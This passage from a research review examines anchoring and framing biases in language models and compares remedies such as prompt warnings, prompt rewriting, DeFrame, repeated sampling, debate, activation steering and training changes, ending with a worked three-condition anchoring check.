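There also seems to be no study of anchoring or gain-loss framing in the same model just before and just after training on human preferences. The cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues changed the instruction data, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. The earlier *Instructed to Bias* comes closer, though it tests related biases. It found that davinci-003, which had RLHF, scored higher than davinci-002 on all five bias measures. But it compared only one such pair of commercial models, and their training may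 have differed in other ways.

The rationality experiment shows that preference training can at least change anchoring. After weighted training on the 205-question set, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer to 44.3 percent of 100 anchoring questions from the larger benchmark, up from 37.7 percent. Both figures are below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Because the choices were simulated, the experiment can't show what a model would learn from real raters.

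Researchers could run the missing test on public models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 from before and after DPO on the same questions, with and without a suggested answer. Replacing the suggestion with a number from a slot machine would turn this into an anchoring test. Testing the rater-bias hypothesis would also require preference pairs that come from people.

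The indirect evidence on framing is mixed so far. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, seven models from 2025 or later showed framing effects in the opposite direction to people's, and the paper gives heavy preference tuning as one possible explanation. If so, preference training gave these models the opposite of raters' framing bias. But the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested in 2026 shifted in the same direction as people, so the direction of the effect depends on the models or the test.

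Models can anchor without preference training, as the base models did in Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine test.

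## Which remedies reduce these biases?

A remedy can change the prompt, how answers are sampled, the model's activations while it runs, or its training. Anyone can reword a prompt or ask again, but changing activations requires access to the model's weights. A remedy is only useful if the model still responds to relevant information and stays good at its other tasks, but few studies check both.

### Telling a model to ignore a number

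Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several prompts meant to reduce anchoring. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a dataset built to study bias in people, varying the hints and running each model 30 times. The hints shifted the models' answers. Lou and Sun then tried remedies on 12 of the questions, which they class as "expert" questions. It was not enough to ask for a chain of thought, have the model start from general principles, tell it to ignore the hint, or ask it to reflect on its answer. Giving the model both the low and the high hint worked better.

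Chain of thought, reflection and instructions to ignore the hint may fail because they all leave the hint in the prompt. A chain of thought comes after the hint, so the model can start its reasoning from it. Reflection adds the anchored first answer to the text, which gives the model a second number to stay close to. A model told to ignore the hint can still attend to it, and must also estimate what it would have answered without it. That estimate can be wrong in either direction. When Jhang asked models to set aside a known outcome, several of them may have overcorrected.

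If the number is deleted from the prompt, it cannot affect the model's answer. But someone has to know that the number is irrelevant. Deleting a 64 that came from a slot machine does no harm, while deleting a client's budget limit makes the answer useless.

The two-sided hints worked on the eight questions where one hint was below the model's unhinted answer and the other was above it. Suppose a model answers 50 without hints and moves 30 percent of the way toward the average of any hints it sees. Hints of 20 and 80 average 50, so the answer stays at 50. Hints of 70 and 90 average 80, so the answer rises to 59. The first pair's effects cancel, but the model is still just as susceptible to hints, and choosing such a pair requires a rough idea of the unanchored answer. Lou and Sun's broader advice, to collect hints from many angles, is easier to follow, and several independent estimates are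 also better evidence than one.

This advice rests on only twelve questions and three related models. Lou and Sun reposted the preprint for open review in January 2025. One reviewer, O'Sullivan (2025), objected to the single set of questions and the small selection of models. Another, Aksoy (2025), saw value in the paper but asked for significant revision.

General warnings also have mixed effects. *CogBias* tested an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, using questions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. It measured how often the model's answer matched the one it gave without the bias-inducing element. For framing, this share rose from 17.7 to 24.3 percent, averaged over three models. For hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, it fell from 42.8 to 21.8 percent. Across all the judgment biases, it fell by 4.4 percentage points.

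### Having the model rewrite the question

If deletion works better than a warning, the model could delete the biased text itself. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD). The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each one is biased. If any is, the model names the kind of bias, rewrites the prompt and checks the new version. It answers the question once it finds no more bias. If each step takes one call, a single round of rewriting takes five calls, including the second check and the answer, and each further round adds three.

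Lyu and colleagues tested SACD on yes-or-no and other two-choice questions about finance, healthcare and law. They added text that favoured the wrong answer, such as "Most people think the correct answer is Option B", a claim that 70 percent of the answers were B, or a threat of punishment for wrongly choosing A. Some prompts combined several of these. The table gives average accuracy over all the biased prompts. "Self-help" is an earlier method that rewrites the prompt once without a diagnosis, and Reflexion has the model revise its answer using its own feedback.

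| Method | GPT-3.5: finance / health / law (%) | GPT-4o: finance / health / law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 49.4 / 26.9 / 55.8 | 61.5 / 32.3 / 50.0 |
| Chain of thought | 62.2 / 39.0 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 49.6 / 62.5 |
| Warning about bias | 54.9 / 41.1 / 59.1 | 72.0 / 43.3 / 64.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.8 / 16.2 / 51.5 | 73.5 / 39.5 / 60.5 |
| Debate between copies | 45.5 / 20.9 / 45.1 | 61.0 / 31.3 / 56.3 |
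| Self-help | 62.0 / 65.1 / 48.3 | 92.5 / 86.8 / 90.8 |
| SACD | 85.3 / 77.6 / 84.6 | 95.0 / 89.8 / 94.0 |

The two methods that rewrite the prompt did best on GPT-4o. SACD's extra steps added only about three points there, but much more on GPT-3.5, the weaker model. Most of the benefit on GPT-3.5 came early. On the finance questions, the first round raised its accuracy by 26.9 points, and all later rounds together added 9.0.

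The test favours deletion, though. Every added sentence pointed to the wrong answer, so a model that removed all such sentences could only improve. In practice, the majority is sometimes right, and adding sentences that point to the correct answer would show how much deletion hurts accuracy. Lyu and colleagues didn't test anchoring, framing or confirmation bias. Their method might work for an anchor that stands in its own sentence. It is less suited to framing, because the slant is in how the prompt states the facts, and deleting the sentence would delete the facts too.

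*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) addresses framing effects by keeping the question's original wording and adding the opposite framing. The model first answers the question as usual. It then rewrites the question in the opposite framing, derives a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and uses the guideline to revise its first answer. This takes four model calls per question, while the methods it was compared with take one to three.

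Their subject is social stereotypes. In BBQ, their main benchmark, a short scenario mentions people from two groups, and a question asks, for example, which of them behaved badly. The scenario doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". Other questions ask about good behaviour. Lim and colleagues score how far the answers follow stereotypes under each framing and define

framing disparity = bias score (positive framing) − bias score (negative framing)

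For questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 under the positive framing and 28.1 under the negative one, a disparity of −41.4. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the size of the disparity by 92 percent on average and the bias score by 93 percent.

However, the main BBQ results cover only scenarios where "unknown" is the right answer, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on both measures. The results therefore don't show whether the model became fairer or just more cautious. The gains were also smaller on a second benchmark, which asks open-ended questions that contain stereotypes. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 4.7 to 1.7 percent there, and the gap between framings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points. Simply asking the model to revise its answer lowered the harmful rate to 2.9 percent.

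Lim and colleagues didn't test choices between gains and losses. Some of their opposite framings also aren't equivalent, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". The investment question from Zhang and colleagues' advice study would be a cleaner test, because the odds are the same in both wordings.

### Asking more than once

Repeating a question removes chance variation but leaves the bias. If a model's answers are biased by b and vary with a standard deviation s, the typical error of the average of k independent answers is

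√(b² + s²/k)

If a model's answers have a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the root-mean-square error is about 22 for one answer and 11 for the average of 25 independent answers. Averaging more answers cannot bring it below 10. Majority voting can make a bias worse. If a model gives the biased answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of 25 independent runs will be biased about 85 percent of the time.

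Debate, in which copies of a model read each other's arguments, lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy in all three fields that Lyu and colleagues tested, though it helped GPT-4o on legal questions. Seeing the other arguments was supposed to help the copies do better, but they had all read the same biased sentence, so they tended to agree on the same mistake. Jhang's method of asking one model for several weighted estimates wasn't a reliable remedy either.

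Asking different versions of the question is more promising than repeating one version. Two calls, one for each framing, will show whether the model's advice depends on the wording, which 25 calls with one wording can't. They won't show which answer is right.

### Changing the model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers take two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they support or challenge a claim, and compute the average difference between the resulting activations, called the steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should push the model's answers in one direction, and subtracting it should push them in the other.

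Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, apply this to loaded questions, which they treat as a source of confirmation bias. One of their examples asks which health risks of the food additive MSG scientists have proven, although the evidence suggests that small doses are safe. The right amount of steering varies between prompts, so MoLaCE runs the model at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, and mixes the resulting probabilities for the next token:

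P(token) = Σ w(strength) · P(token | strength)

The weights w sum to 1 and depend on how closely the prompt's activations match the steering vector. If three strengths had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gave "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mixture's "yes" probability would be 0.41.

The table shows accuracy before and after MoLaCE in four cases. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The last column is the share of items that a model answered correctly under a neutral wording and two opposite slants.

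| Model and benchmark | Neutral wording (%) | Negative slant (%) | Right under all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 64.2 → 74.2 | 52.1 → 79.2 | 29.9 → 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | 61.9 → 85.2 | 60.3 → 86.3 | 56.2 → 78.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, TruthfulQA | 27.0 → 45.1 | 21.2 → 43.3 | 20.8 → 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2 → 67.2 | 64.2 → 66.5 | 59.0 → 49.9 |

Mistral's result on TruthfulQA is the clearest evidence of debiasing, because accuracy rose much more under the negative slant than under the neutral wording. On BoolQ, accuracy rose by 26 points with the negative slant but also by 23 with neutral wording, so most of that gain has little to do with slanted questions. Llama became more accurate on each version of the MMLU questions but less consistent across them, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

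Debate was a poor substitute here too. When four copies of Mistral debated for two rounds, the share of TruthfulQA items it got right under all three wordings fell from 29.9 to 12.1 percent.

MoLaCE needs no extra calls to the model, but it needs more computation for each token. The models have 32 layers, and the steering starts at layer 16. If the program runs the first 16 layers once and the rest seven times, each token takes 16 + 7 × 16 = 128 layer computations instead of 32, or four times as many. That is less than a debate in which four copies answer twice. Kim and Torr tested several kinds of slanted questions but no other bias, so it is unknown whether MoLaCE would reduce anchoring.

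The steering experiments in *CogBias* do cover anchoring and framing, as part of a group of judgment biases. The researchers computed a vector from prompts that encouraged or discouraged relying on a mental shortcut, then subtracted it from the activations in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B:

new activations = old activations − α · v

where v is the vector and α the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent, depending on the model and the group of biases. The vectors worked almost equally well on question templates that the researchers had held back.

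The paper's own control experiments weaken the case that this is a general remedy. At a strength of 1.5, the researchers compared the learned vectors with 100 random ones. On judgment biases, the learned vector lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121 and the random ones by 0.111. In Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Vectors learned from one group of biases also worked about as well on the others. The researchers concede that these results fit a simpler explanation, that any large enough disturbance lowers the score. Success on new templates is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents a bias.

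Steering also harms other abilities more than the headline figure suggests. The researchers report that Llama lost an average of less than one percentage point on 25 benchmarks, but they measured this at a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5 to 9 percent. The larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Qwen lost 19 points on average when steered strongly against judgment biases, and 50.5 points on a medical exam. In preliminary runs with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100 to 6.7 percent at a strength of 0.5. A model in that state may give fewer biased answers only because it gives fewer sensible answers.

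### Changing the training

Training takes a lot of computation once, whereas rewriting, debate and steering add computation to every question. Some results are encouraging. Jhaveri and colleagues' training on opposites partly carried over to a different game, and giving doubtful raters' choices less weight helped where a judge could recognise the bias. Reasoning models anchored least on the SynAnchors questions, though their training in reasoning may not be the cause. *CogBias* cites earlier work in which training on synthetic data reduced sycophancy. None of these results shows that training against one bias reduces the others.

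### A check with three conditions

Before applying a remedy, a user can check whether the model has the bias. Jhang's random numbers hardly changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so an anchoring remedy would have had little to correct. To test for anchoring, the user can ask the same question with no anchor, a low anchor and a high anchor, several times each, starting a new conversation every time.

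Suppose the question is how many weeks a small library needs to move to a new building. Two versions start with "A random number generator produced 10" or the same sentence with 40, and the version without an anchor says only that the generator produced a number. These are made-up answers from five runs of each:

| Condition | Answers (weeks) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 21 | 1.6 |
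| Low anchor (10) | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 18 | 1.6 |
| High anchor (40) | 24, 26, 27, 28, 30 | 27 | 2.2 |

The means under the two anchors are 9 weeks apart, which gives an anchoring index of 9/30, or 0.30. To see whether chance could explain the gap, compare it with its standard error, which depends on the spread within each condition:

√(1.6²/5 + 2.2²/5) ≈ 1.2

The gap is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Compared with the condition without an anchor, the high anchor moved the answer by 6 weeks and the low one by 3. If the answers in each condition had varied with a standard deviation of 10 weeks, the standard error would have been 6.3 weeks, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. With that spread but 20 runs per condition, the standard error would fall to 3.2 weeks, and the gap would be convincing again.

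The runs need a temperature above 0 and a question whose answer the model can't have memorised. One question can't show how a model behaves in general, so a user who cares about the result should repeat the check on several questions of the kind they ask.

The same check can be used to test a remedy. If the means become 20, 21 and 22 in the low, unanchored and high conditions, the index has fallen to 0.07. If all three means become 35, the anchoring is gone, but the remedy has changed the answer in some other way and may have made it worse. A fourth condition can present the number as the moving company's own estimate. A good remedy should let the model use that estimate but ignore the random number.

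### What a working remedy reveals about the cause

A remedy can reduce a bias without addressing its cause. For example, deleting the anchor stops anchoring whatever caused it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that DeFrame doesn't identify where the bias came from. Without the random vectors in *CogBias*, a researcher might have concluded from the learned vector's success that it represented the bias.

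Changes to training are more informative, but they show what can change a bias, not where it came from.

A simple prompt experiment could test part of the causal-mask hypothesis. With the mask, a warning placed after the number can affect only later tokens, not how the model processes the number itself. If this contributes to anchoring, a warning placed before the number should work better. The order could also matter for other reasons, such as position bias, so researchers would need to run the same prompts on a model like T5, which reads its prompt without the mask. If the early warning had the same advantage in T5, the mask would not be the explanation.
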